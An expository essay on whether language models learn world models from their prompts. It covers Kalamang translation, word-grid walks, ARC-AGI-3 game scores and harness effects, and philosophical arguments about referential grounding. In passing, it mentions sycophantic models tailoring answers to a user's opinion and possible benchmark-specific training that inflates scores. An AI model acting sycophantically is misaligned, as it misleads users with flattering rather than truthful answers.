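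The true codes gave GPT-3 no advantage, which is a little surprising given how many web pages list them. This suggests that GPT-3 used the relations between colours rather than remembered pairs. Patel and Pavlick take this as a sign that a model can learn a conceptual structure from text and then need only a few examples to connect it to a new domain. But success rates of 36% and 45% could easily come from a model with only a rough idea of the structure, and a larger or newer model may have a better one.

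### A language from one book

Flipped labels and rotated grids rearrange what a model already knows. Kalamang is a better test of new information because the language barely appears on the web. *Cartridges* (2025) describes the materials of a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book: a grammar of Kalamang, a word list with English descriptions, and 375 Kalamang-English sentence pairs. A model receives some or all of this in its prompt and must translate new sentences. A selection of the most useful chapters alone runs to about 100,000 tokens.

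A model that translates a Kalamang sentence correctly must have got the words from the book in its prompt. The words are clearly new information, but the model has them only while the book stays in the prompt.

A grammar book contains both explanations and example sentences. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) tested which of these helps a model translate, by comparing prompts that contained a whole grammar book of Kalamang, only its example sentences with their translations, or only the remaining text. Most of the benefit came from the example sentences. For one sentence, about a hundred coconut leaves and somebody's father's family, the prompt with the whole book produced the worst translation. Only the prompt with just the examples got the coconut leaves mostly right, but its translation lost the father's family and the number of leaves. None of the researchers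 spoke Kalamang, so they could examine individual translations closely only when the output was English.

Experiments with a much simpler world suggest that models can apply rules as well as imitate examples. *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) used a text game in which pouring water on a carrot seed produces a grown carrot, and feeding grown plants to a baby animal makes it grow. A small language model, Phi-3-mini, predicted the result of each action. A second copy of the model proposed rules in plain English, and the system tended to keep those that made the observed results more probable.

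With these rules in its prompt, the first copy predicted every type of event better than it did without them, at least when hand-written programs chose which actions to try. The quality of the rules depended on the observations. A program that acted at random seldom made anything grow, so its data helped little in finding the rules of growth. Levy and colleagues used only a few rules, each of which applied directly to the next event. Translating a Kalamang sentence may require combining several rules scattered through a book, and a translated example already shows the combined result.

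### Recognising or learning an environment

*Context and Diversity Matter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) applies the distinction between recognition and learning to world models. In environment recognition, the model has stored a separate set of predictions for each environment it trained in, and it uses recent experience only to identify which one it is in. In environment learning, it builds its predictions from recent experience. If pulling a lever opened the door in seven of the last ten attempts, the model predicts that the lever will work 70% of the time, whether or not it has encountered such a door before.

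Wang and colleagues derive upper limits on the error of both methods in a new environment. With $T$ steps of experience, the limit for environment learning is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,|O|\,|S|\,|A|\,\log(4|O|/\delta)}{T}},$$

where $|O|$, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of possible observations, states and actions, and the limit holds with probability $1-\delta$. It keeps shrinking as experience accumulates. The limit for environment recognition has an extra term that never shrinks, namely the error of the best-matching environment from training. Someone who knows only Paris and Rome can quickly work out that a new city is more like Rome, but a map of Rome won't get them around Naples.

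The formula is more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting how many steps learning will take. For a grid with 25 squares and four possible moves, it requires almost four million steps to guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95% probability. But it shows why learning is easier in simple environments, and why recognition becomes less attractive as the number of training environments grows.

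The experiments support this. In one, models had to predict the motion of a pole balanced on a cart while gravity, the masses and the length of the pole varied. A model trained on four combinations of these values predicted the motion well for those four and badly for new ones. A model trained on 8,000 combinations did much better on new ones, but it needed more than ten steps of experience to overtake the first model. A version of the four-combination model from earlier in training also handled new combinations better than the fully trained one, which suggests that long training on a few environments can make a model recognize those environments instead of learning new ones from the prompt.

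In another experiment, the models explored mazes and predicted what they would see next. All the training sets had the same number of images. The table shows how well the predicted images matched the real ones, measured by PSNR. Higher is better, and a gain of three points means about half the squared error.

| Training data | Familiar mazes, after 10,000 steps | New mazes, after 1 step | New mazes, after 100 steps | New mazes, after 10,000 steps |
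|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 mazes, long visits | 25.1 | 16.4 | 23.2 | 24.7 |
| 32,000 mazes, short visits | 20.5 | 18.5 | 19.6 | 20.3 |
| 128 mazes, long visits | 26.0 | 17.5 | 21.0 | 21.5 |

Both variety and long visits were necessary. The model with both was the worst of the three after one step in a new maze and by far the best after 10,000 steps. Its performance also fell more when the experimenters shuffled some of the images in its recent experience, as we would expect if it was using them.

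These are purpose-built models that take in images and actions, so the results don't carry over directly to language models. Wang and colleagues' analysis gives no clear prediction for language models. Pretraining text is extremely varied, which should favour learning, but it describes situations far more complicated than mazes, which should favour recognition.

### How far a prompt can go beyond pretraining

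A prompt can supply facts that the pretraining text left out, such as the meaning of a Kalamang word or the angle of a rotated grid. But to go beyond the cases in the prompt, the model needs some knowledge of how they relate to other cases, and most of that knowledge comes from pretraining. GPT-3 could place unseen colours because it already had a rough knowledge of how colours relate. A reader of the Kalamang book needs to know what a verb is and how translations usually work.

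How much this restricts a model depends on how general its earlier learning was. A network that has memorised five concepts fails on a sixth, while one that has learned linear regression can find any slope. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, mentions transformers that generalise to kinds of function absent from their pretraining. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) also describes models solving tasks outside the range of their training. Many explanations of this ability assume that the network condenses the prompt into a single internal direction representing the task. The 2026 paper finds that these explanations fail for nested brackets, where the symbols allowed next depend on every bracket still open and a short summary cannot hold enough information.

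Correct answers also don't show that a model has learned the whole rule. A model that sees only small, round, red objects labelled "yes" can do well for a long time by using colour alone. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) therefore examines which parts of a concept a model recovers from its examples, as well as whether its next answer is right. Nobody can check everything in a large language model's pretraining text, so a researcher testing whether the model has learned a new structure from its prompt has to invent one that no earlier document could have contained.

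## Can a model build a new world model from its prompt and use it?

Translations alone can't show whether a model that translates Kalamang using a grammar book has built an internal model of the language or is only matching phrases. To find out, researchers put observations of a small invented world in a prompt and examine the network's activations. They have found internal maps of such worlds, but the networks often couldn't use them.

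### A hidden grid of words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a random walk in which each step moved to a word directly above, below or beside the current one. The prompt listed the words in the order of the walk, for example *apple bird milk sand sun plane opera*, and never mentioned a grid. The model, usually Llama-3.1-8B, had to predict a possible next word. Its accuracy was the total probability it gave to the current word's neighbours.

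To look for the grid inside the model, Park and colleagues averaged the activations for each word over the last 50 words of the prompt, which gave one long vector per word. They plotted the vectors using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. As the prompt grew longer, the 16 points formed a slightly distorted copy of the grid. In a similar experiment with a ring of words, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, presumably because both are fruit. In a later layer they were on opposite sides, as they were in the ring.

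Two-dimensional plots can mislead, so the researchers also calculated a quantity called Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar vectors. It would also be zero if every word had the same vector, but a version of the measure that rules this out gave similar, noisier results. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

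They also put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The two main directions in the activations still showed the ordinary week learned in pretraining, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. Yet with a long enough prompt, the model's predictions followed the new ring.

It is less clear that this counts as a learned world model in the strict sense, because the raw input already contains the grid's structure. Adjacent words in the prompt are always neighbours on the grid.

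### Mapping or copying

For the same reason, a model can predict the walk without any map. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) attributes the predictions to two kinds of attention head, the units that move information between positions in a text. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each position. Induction heads find earlier occurrences of the current word and predict whatever came after it. If "bird" once followed "apple", the model predicts "bird" the next time it reads "apple", and in a random walk, a step that has already been taken is always allowed.

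Park and colleagues had considered copying and rejected it. If the words came up independently, the chance that a given word has already occurred in a prompt of $l$ words would be

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^l,$$

where $n$ is the number of words on the grid. Llama's accuracy followed a different curve, with a slow phase and then a fast one. But for 16 words the formula gives 96% after only 50 words, while Llama needed about 1,000 to reach an accuracy of 0.90 in Arditi's replication. The comparison rules out perfect copying, but a model that copies imperfectly would also be slow.

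Arditi tested the copying explanation by switching heads off. Accuracy fell from about 0.90 to 0.40 without the 32 strongest induction heads, and to 0.30 without the 32 strongest previous-token heads. Switching off 32 other heads at random lowered it only to about 0.85. The grid was still visible in the activations without the induction heads, even though the model predicted badly, but it disappeared without the previous-token heads.

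A simple simulation suggests why. Arditi took 16 random vectors, one for each place on the grid, and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. After this single step, a PCA plot showed the grid clearly. Previous-token heads mix each word with the one before it, which is always a neighbour, so the map in Llama may be a by-product of copying. But these heads are active from the start, so the simulation doesn't explain why the grid takes so many words to appear.

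Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, think the model both copies from its prompt and represents the structure behind it. They gave Llama prompts that switched between walks on a grid and walks on a ring of the same 16 words. When a prompt mixed the two evenly, they found both structures in the activations, in separate directions. They argue that copying alone would have produced a blend. They also took the activation at the last word of a grid prompt and inserted it while the model processed a ring prompt. When they did this in late layers, the model predicted the grid's neighbours almost as strongly as if it had read the grid prompt. It also favoured pairs of words that had never occurred together in the ring prompt.

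This last result is weaker than it looks because the inserted activation came from a prompt in which those pairs could have occurred, so it may have carried a copied prediction. A better test added one general "grid minus ring" direction, calculated from other prompts. This recovered about 45% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt, which is hard to explain by copying particular pairs. However, the direction worked much less well for pairs that the prompt had not contained.

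Kowalyshyn and colleagues also found that Llama learned the ring sooner than the grid, which they interpret as a preference for simpler structures. But the ring has 16 links and the grid has 24, so each link of the ring appears more often in a prompt of the same length. That would also help a model that only copies from its prompt.

### Maps that models don't use

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether a language model that forms a map from a walk in its prompt can use that map for more than continuing the walk. They call a representation *deployable* in a context if it causally affects the model's response there, and *inert* if it is present but does not. It is *flexibly* deployable if the model can also use it in contexts other than the one that produced it. So the same map could be deployable while the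 model continues the walk and inert when a user asks a question about the map.

They tested instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (13 billion). The hidden worlds were grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. For each model and world, they ran the tests at the prompt length where distances between words in the model's activations best matched distances in the hidden world.

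The first test was next-word prediction, with the walk in one of two places. When the researchers put the walk at the start of the model's own reply, the models only had to continue it, and they reliably gave a legal next word. When the walk was in the user's message, a few formatting tokens separated its last word from the prediction, and the models struggled. The representations were about equally good in both cases, and longer walks didn't help. We would expect this from a copying mechanism, because an induction head looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and that token is now part of the formatting instead of a word from the walk.

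In the second test, which Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modelling, the model must use the map for a new purpose. Suppose the top row of a small grid is *city, ink, toy*, the middle row is *air, baby, zoo*, and the bottom row is *wing, cat, jam*. After a long walk on this grid, the prompt gives the examples *ink → cat* and *toy → jam* and then asks about *city*. The rule is to go two steps down, so the answer is *wing*, which the ordinary meanings of the words don't help to find. The real prompts used larger worlds and six or ten examples, and the researchers tried 1,000 arrangements of the words for each combination of world and rule.

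On the 16-word grid, the models got about 40% of answers right for both the one-step and the two-step rule, which was among their better results but not much better than guessing. For the one-step rule, choosing at random among words that had appeared next to the word being asked about is right about 30% of the time on a grid and 50% on a line. For the two-step rule on the 16-word grid, every example goes from the top half to the bottom half, so no word appears twice. The six examples and the question use 13 words, so a random guess among the remaining three is right a third of the time.

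The rules were not too hard, since some models answered over 75% of the questions on the 16-word grid correctly when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word. The activations for the words reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples than in the walk, which suggests that, without the coordinates, the models had partly lost the map by the time they needed it. Showing the models completed versions of the task first made little difference, so a failure to connect the examples with the walk seems a less likely explanation.

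Lepori and colleagues then tried GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models did much better than Gemma and OLMo on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When the prompt gave the coordinates, both Gemini models got nearly everything right. When asked what structure a walk came from, the models usually mentioned a grid of the right size, which counted as correct even if they would have misplaced the words on it. Their main difficulty therefore seems to be working out a usable map in the first place. Outsiders can't examine these models' activations, so we don't know whether they also contain a map that the models fail to use in their written reasoning.

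Removing written reasoning made Gemini Pro worse at the task but sometimes made Flash better. The models failed on grids even though someone with a pencil could list each word's neighbours, start with the four words that have only two (the corners), and fill in the rest. These were the leading models of 2025, but both companies have since released much stronger ones.

### Games without instructions

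The models in these experiments received a record of somebody else's walk and couldn't choose where to go next to settle a doubt. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 135 small video games that players have to figure out as they go. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and 110 of them are private, so a model can't have read about those.

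For each level a model completes, it scores approximately

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

where $a$ is the number of actions it took and $h$ is the number a typical successful human took. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human earns 25%, and one that needs ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. A score of 30% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved 30% of the games.

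The human comparison comes from a controlled study of 458 people, described in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but its estimate is still useful because the 100% figure doesn't measure ordinary human performance.

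The best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported that these two newer models did no better. Its review of 160 replays identified a common failure, "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model correctly learns what an action does but doesn't understand how the game works. Scores then rose steeply, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and its September report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

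| Model | Games | What the model keeps between moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Private | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Private | Standard | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Private | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Its private reasoning and a summary of older moves | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Private | Its private reasoning and a summary of older moves | 99.9% |

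The third column depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness treats all models alike and lets them carry forward only the notes they write. Astra scored 99.9% on the other harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models, so that score can't be compared with the 0.50% from March or the 30.2% from July. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. The like-for-like improvement, from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months, is still very large.

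Astra's notes show what it had worked out. One reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the turn number, the player's position, what the player is carrying (nothing), and the direction the player is facing. Others list game rules and the exact order of planned moves. In a separate test where Astra could run code, it wrote a program for navigating a maze, extended it to handle combat and then moving patrols, and wrote another program that compared its predictions with what happened. This is a world model in the action-based sense, and Astra used it to win.

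But the world model was at least partly in the notes and programs, not only in the network's activations. This may explain much of the contrast with the word grids. Gemma often succeeded when the prompt spelled out the grid, and both Gemini models nearly always did. Astra spelled out the structure for itself. A model that can turn its observations into an accurate written description doesn't need a flexibly deployable map in its activations, because it can reread the description at every move. The two tests differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this, including the age of the models and the freedom to experiment.

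### Where the gains came from

The information about each private game almost certainly came from the prompt, because the rules weren't available anywhere else. In OpenAI's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher when the harness kept more of that information. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest moves once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at every turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising older moves raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same weights, and the model generated one-sixth as much text.

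It is harder to say how much reinforcement-trained reasoning contributed. On the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at the lowest reasoning effort to 62.7% at the highest, but it scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off. With OpenAI's memory features, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including with reasoning off. So extra reasoning during the game seems to matter most when the model can't keep its earlier conclusions. Comparing these settings doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, because a model with reasoning switched off still has the weights that reinforcement learning produced. Measuring that effect would require testing the same model before and after this training on the same harness.

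The older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles provide indirect evidence. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, which takes people about 30 seconds. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, base models did badly on these puzzles as of 2026, and the breakthrough came with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. This suggests that training to reason helps models learn rules from a prompt, either by adding an ability or by bringing out one they already had.

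Practice on similar tasks may also account for some of the gains. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, but ARC Prize suspects that the leading models have trained on large numbers of similar puzzles. When its staff gave Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle written in numbers, without mentioning the benchmark or any colours, the model's reasoning included the benchmark's colours for those numbers, green for 3 and magenta for 6. A developer could likewise generate thousands of practice games in the style of ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder considers targeted training data and reinforcement learning plausible reasons for Opus 5's jump in July, and notes that Anthropic hasn't explained it.

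Help from people who know the games can also raise scores without transferring to new ones. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public ones so that practicing on the public ones alone wouldn't be enough to win.

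Practice on similar games matters a great deal when judging how well a model handles a new kind of task, but less when judging whether it can build a world model from its prompt. A model that has practised on thousands of games may have learned to try every key and watch what moves, but it still has to discover the rules of the next game by playing it. Varied practice also taught the models of Wang and colleagues to learn new mazes from experience.

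With OpenAI's memory features, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now finds that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even when they won.

Evidence from games outside the benchmark is more anecdotal. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training cutoff. This was a single run with no human baseline, and the training data presumably included a good deal about the first *Slay the Spire*.

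ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence, because the games are much simpler than the real world. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every game has a fixed, reachable goal. A player can therefore establish a rule with a single well-chosen test. Learning the behavior of a lock that opens on seven tries out of ten would require many tests and a model that can represent probabilities. Success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that Astra could learn such a model.

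## Do RLHF and in-context learning give a model's words reference to things?

GPT-6 Astra's notes gave a player's position in a game as (24,20), and anyone who compares them with the screen can see what they describe. The notes have referential grounding if they are about the player even without such a reader, and no game score can settle whether they do. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a model trained only on text can have referential grounding, and that RLHF is the clearest way to get it. They first posted the paper in 2023, and the versions they revised in 2025 and published in 2026 give less weight to in-context learning.

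### Getting out of the dictionary

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything by themselves. He imagined a system that knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry leads only to other entries, so the system never gets from the word for "horse" to a horse. A language model computes with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols, but it seems to be in the same position. Its vectors for "dog" and "puppy" are close together because the words occur in similar contexts, but that closeness relates vectors only to other vectors. Bender and Koller raise a similar worry when they argue that a model can't learn meaning from form alone.

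Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's states and outputs have intrinsic meaning, which doesn't depend on an outside interpreter. If ants happen to trace a word in the sand, the word means nothing until a person reads it. The claim that language models' states and outputs have intrinsic meaning is modest, because it doesn't imply that the models understand anything. Cells in the visual cortex, for example, can represent an edge without understanding what an edge is.

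Researchers use "grounding" in at least five senses. The word "dog" has *sensorimotor* grounding if a system links it to sights, sounds or movements, and *relational* grounding if a system links it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry". It has *communicative* grounding when two speakers make sure they mean the same thing by it, and *epistemic* grounding when a system connects it to a store of facts about dogs. All four connect the word to further representations, without explaining how those representations are connected to dogs. *Referential* grounding is the connection between a representation and the dog itself, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only this kind solves the grounding problem.

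### Why a good map isn't enough

An internal map can accurately match something without being about it. Language models do contain such maps. *The Vector Grounding Problem* cites a finding by Liétard and colleagues that several models encoded the coordinates of cities and the borders between countries better than chance, and that larger models did better. It also cites a comparison of 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images, which found simple linear mappings between their internal spaces.

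But structural likeness is too easy to find. Suppose a model has $n$ internal states, and some relation $R$ holds between certain pairs of them. Take any $n$ things in the world and match them to the states one to one, in whatever way you like, with $h(a)$ as the thing matched to state $a$. Then define a relation $S$ between the things by

$$S(h(a), h(b)) \iff R(a, b).$$

The states now have the same structure as the things, whatever the things are. The mathematician Max Newman made essentially this objection in 1928. Allowing only natural relations would rule out the most contrived cases, but five shades of grey ordered by darkness would still have the same structure as five people ordered by height. So shared structure can help determine what a map is about only in combination with something else.

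One missing requirement is a causal connection. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. A language model has no such direct connection to dogs, but people who have met dogs write about them, and the model trains on what they write. Human thought often depends on similar chains. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned of it from others, who may have learned of it the same way. The 2023 version of the paper describes a language model as one more link in a chain of testimony. It adds that even the form of language carries traces of the world, as when "Veni, vidi, vici" lists Caesar's actions in the order he performed them.

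Still, smoke doesn't represent fire. A representation has to inform some system that uses it, and it has to be capable of being wrong. Smoke from a chemical reaction isn't a mistaken report of a fire. Cells in the visual cortex can be wrong, because natural selection favoured them for detecting edges. When they respond to the Kanizsa triangle, an illusion in which people see edges that aren't there, they fail at what they were selected to do.

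The abstract of the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* gives two conditions for referential grounding. The system's states must have suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. Learning can count as selection, so the history need not be evolutionary. Such theories are called teleosemantic because they explain a state's meaning by its function.

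### What a model's states are for

The immediate function of a language model, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call its "proximate" function, is to predict tokens. Success at this depends only on the text. If 60% of documents claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a base model that gives this claim a probability of 60% is doing what pretraining selected it to do, whether or not the claim is true.

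A model may also have an *ultimate* function, a broader task that it accomplishes by predicting tokens, such as describing the world correctly. RLHF can give a model this kind of function. Developers tell raters to prefer truthful answers, so whether an answer deserves a reward depends on facts outside the text. Internal states that help produce true answers survive training because of the information they carry. If the trained model then claims that the Wall is visible from the Moon, it fails at one of its functions and so misrepresents the Wall. The revised paper makes this argument for preference fine-tuning in general, so the argument needn't depend on reinforcement learning.

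A few-shot prompt might also give a model's words reference, but only temporarily. In Patel and Pavlick's experiment with colour codes, the actual colour determined whether the model's answer was right. The 2023 paper argues that such a prompt can give the model a worldly function, at least if it requires truthful answers. But the function disappears with the prompt, which the paper acknowledges is quite unlike human reference.

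Pretraining alone may sometimes be enough for reference. Othello-GPT's only explicit task was to predict moves, but the most efficient way to do this was to keep track of the board. Tracking the board might therefore be an ultimate function of some of the network's states, even though nobody rewarded the network for doing so. One could object that Othello-GPT saw only notation, and so learned only facts about notation. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the rules it learned are about discs and squares, which are not parts of language.

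In 2023, the main argument was based on RLHF, the second on few-shot prompts, and the most speculative on pretraining. The abstract of the revised paper presents only two arguments, one from preference fine-tuning and one from pretraining in limited domains, although the introduction still mentions tasks given in a prompt. In a Brains Blog post after publication, Coelho Mollo and Millière call the fine-tuning argument their "most straightforward" and the text prediction argument more tentative, and they don't mention in-context learning.

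### Why images and robots may not help

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in their 2023 paper that training a model on pictures of dogs needn't make it refer to dogs. Their example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images with captions. One part of CLIP turns images into vectors and another turns captions into vectors. Training makes the vectors of a matching image and caption more similar and those of other pairs less similar. CLIP can then pick the most suitable caption for a new picture. It has some sensorimotor grounding because it links words to images. But the correct caption in training is the one that came with the picture, so Coelho Mollo and Millière see no obvious source for a function that depends on the world.

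They also imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A model that learned to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would connect "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick. It would have far more information about the world than a language model has. But its immediate function would be to predict recordings, just as a language model's is to predict text, so the same question about reference would arise.

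The argument about CLIP is hard to reconcile with the one about Othello. If predicting moves can select for states that track a board, matching pictures to captions could select for states that track dogs, since a dog is usually what connects a photograph to the caption "my dog on the beach". It is easier to defend the more general claim in the later versions, that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference and that what matters is how the model learned from them.

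Connecting a language model to a robot raises the same issue. In Google's SayCan, a language model breaks up a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and a robot carries them out. The language model doesn't train on whether the robot succeeds, so the robot's movements can't give the model's states a new function. By contrast, *The Vector Grounding Problem* credits with reference an agent that Felix Hill and colleagues trained in a virtual room. The agent was told that an unfamiliar object was "a dax" and was rewarded for picking up the right object when asked for a dax. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that some recent robot models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, also train on perception and action together, which makes them better candidates for reference than a language model attached to a separate robot.

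They leave open what is doing the referring when a language model works with tools and an external memory. It could be the model, the whole system, or a process that extends over many steps. Astra's game notes illustrate the difficulty, because the network wrote them but the harness preserved them between moves.

### Truth or approval

An objection to the argument from RLHF is that raters reward what they believe, which may be false. Suppose every rater believes the myth about the Great Wall. Training then selects for states that help the model answer "yes" when asked if it is true. The rewards are the same whether these states have the function of tracking the truth, which makes "yes" an error, or of tracking what raters accept, which makes it a success.

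The 2023 paper replies that a system doesn't have to be accurate to represent something. A prey animal may flee from a hundred rustling bushes when only one hides a predator. Its alarm is still about predators, and frequent false alarms make sense because missing a predator is much more dangerous than fleeing for no reason.

This answers the worry about unreliable raters, but not the whole objection. The alarm is about predators because real predators explain why it evolved, since animals without it were more likely to be eaten. For the parallel to hold, the truth of the model's answers has to explain why they were rewarded. It does when raters know or check the facts. When raters can only judge whether an answer sounds right, their approval explains the reward, whether or not the answer is true.

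So the argument works much better for some subjects than for others, even within one model. It also works better for outcome rewards than for rewards based on human ratings, because a program that fails its tests gets no reward, whatever raters think of it.

But approval is also a fact about the world. A sycophantic model adjusts its answers to the user's opinion, which exists outside the text. Training that rewards agreement might therefore make some of the model's states refer to people's beliefs instead of to walls and moons. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that what a model represents may not match human concepts, and may even be "alien", which leaves room for something like this.

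### Whose function is it?

Wolfgang Stegemann, a reader of the Brains Blog post, raised a different objection, arguing that all the meaning comes from people, who write the training text, set the targets and interpret the results. A thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, he wrote, and a more complicated causal chain changes nothing in principle. Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, made a similar objection by comparing a language model to a PID controller, a device, such as a car's cruise control, that corrects its output according to measured errors. Engineers also tune controllers to guide successful behaviour, and in both cases people decide what counts as success.

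*The Vector Grounding Problem* contains a reply to part of this. How a system came to have meaning is a separate question from whether its meaning now depends on an interpreter. Someone who learned about uranium from a teacher can still think about uranium after the teacher dies. Likewise, a model's states might owe their function to the people who set its targets without needing those people to interpret them afterwards. The point about understanding doesn't apply, since the paper doesn't claim that models understand.

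Kryszak's comparison is more difficult to answer. If we explain meaning by function, we can hardly deny that a well-tuned cruise control represents the car's speed in some minimal sense. We can accept this, but then reference is less impressive, and we learn little about how much of the world a language model has captured by showing that its words refer.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved. One reason for doubt is that a language model is connected to the world only through the people who wrote its training text. The uranium example only partly answers this doubt, because a person who has never seen uranium has at least handled other metals. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a language model's complete dependence on other people's contact with the world differs substantially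 from the biological case. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, more modestly attributes to language models only a derivative form of reference that depends on language.

### Is learning from a prompt the right kind of learning?

If a state gets its function from a history of selection, it is unclear how one prompt could provide enough history. The weights don't change, and in an ordinary few-shot prompt nobody scores the model's attempts. The 2023 paper argues in reply that in-context learning is functionally equivalent to gradient descent and therefore counts as genuine learning. But Shen and colleagues treat that equivalence as an open hypothesis for real language models, so the reply relies on a disputed result.

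Whether in-context learning provides reference may depend on how the model uses the examples in its prompt. If it corrects an internal prediction against them, as von Oswald and colleagues' regression networks did, something like selection takes place within a single prompt. But if it only uses them to identify which familiar task to perform, any function that its states have must come from earlier training. Prompts probably don't all work in the same way, so in-context learning might provide reference in some cases and not in others.

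### Do words bring their reference with them?

A model's words may already refer to things without RLHF or a special prompt. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen made a case for this in 2024, drawing on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. *Language Models and Externalism* (Ostertag, 2025) sets out and criticises their argument.

One of Mandelkern and Linzen's examples is Luke, who reads the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" and repeats it. It was Gödel who proved this, and Luke knows nothing else about Peano. Luke still says something false about Peano, because his use of the name goes back through other people's uses to Peano himself. Another example is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that in place of water it has a different liquid, XYZ, which looks and behaves the same. Before anyone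 knows any chemistry, people on both planets have the same beliefs about what they call "water", but the word refers to H₂O here and to XYZ there. The difference seems to come from which liquid was involved in the word's history. The words in a language model's training text have such histories too, and Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that this may be enough for the model's words to refer.

Ostertag objects that the history of a word doesn't single out its referent. History can explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, since there was no XYZ around, but not why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, which is part of every H₂O molecule. Ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who distinguish the two, but chemists use "water" in more than one way. They also ask for a glass of drinking water, and what they count as water in the laboratory depends on the experiment. To say which of their uses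 matter, we seem to need the speakers' beliefs and intentions, which the appeal to history was supposed to make unnecessary.

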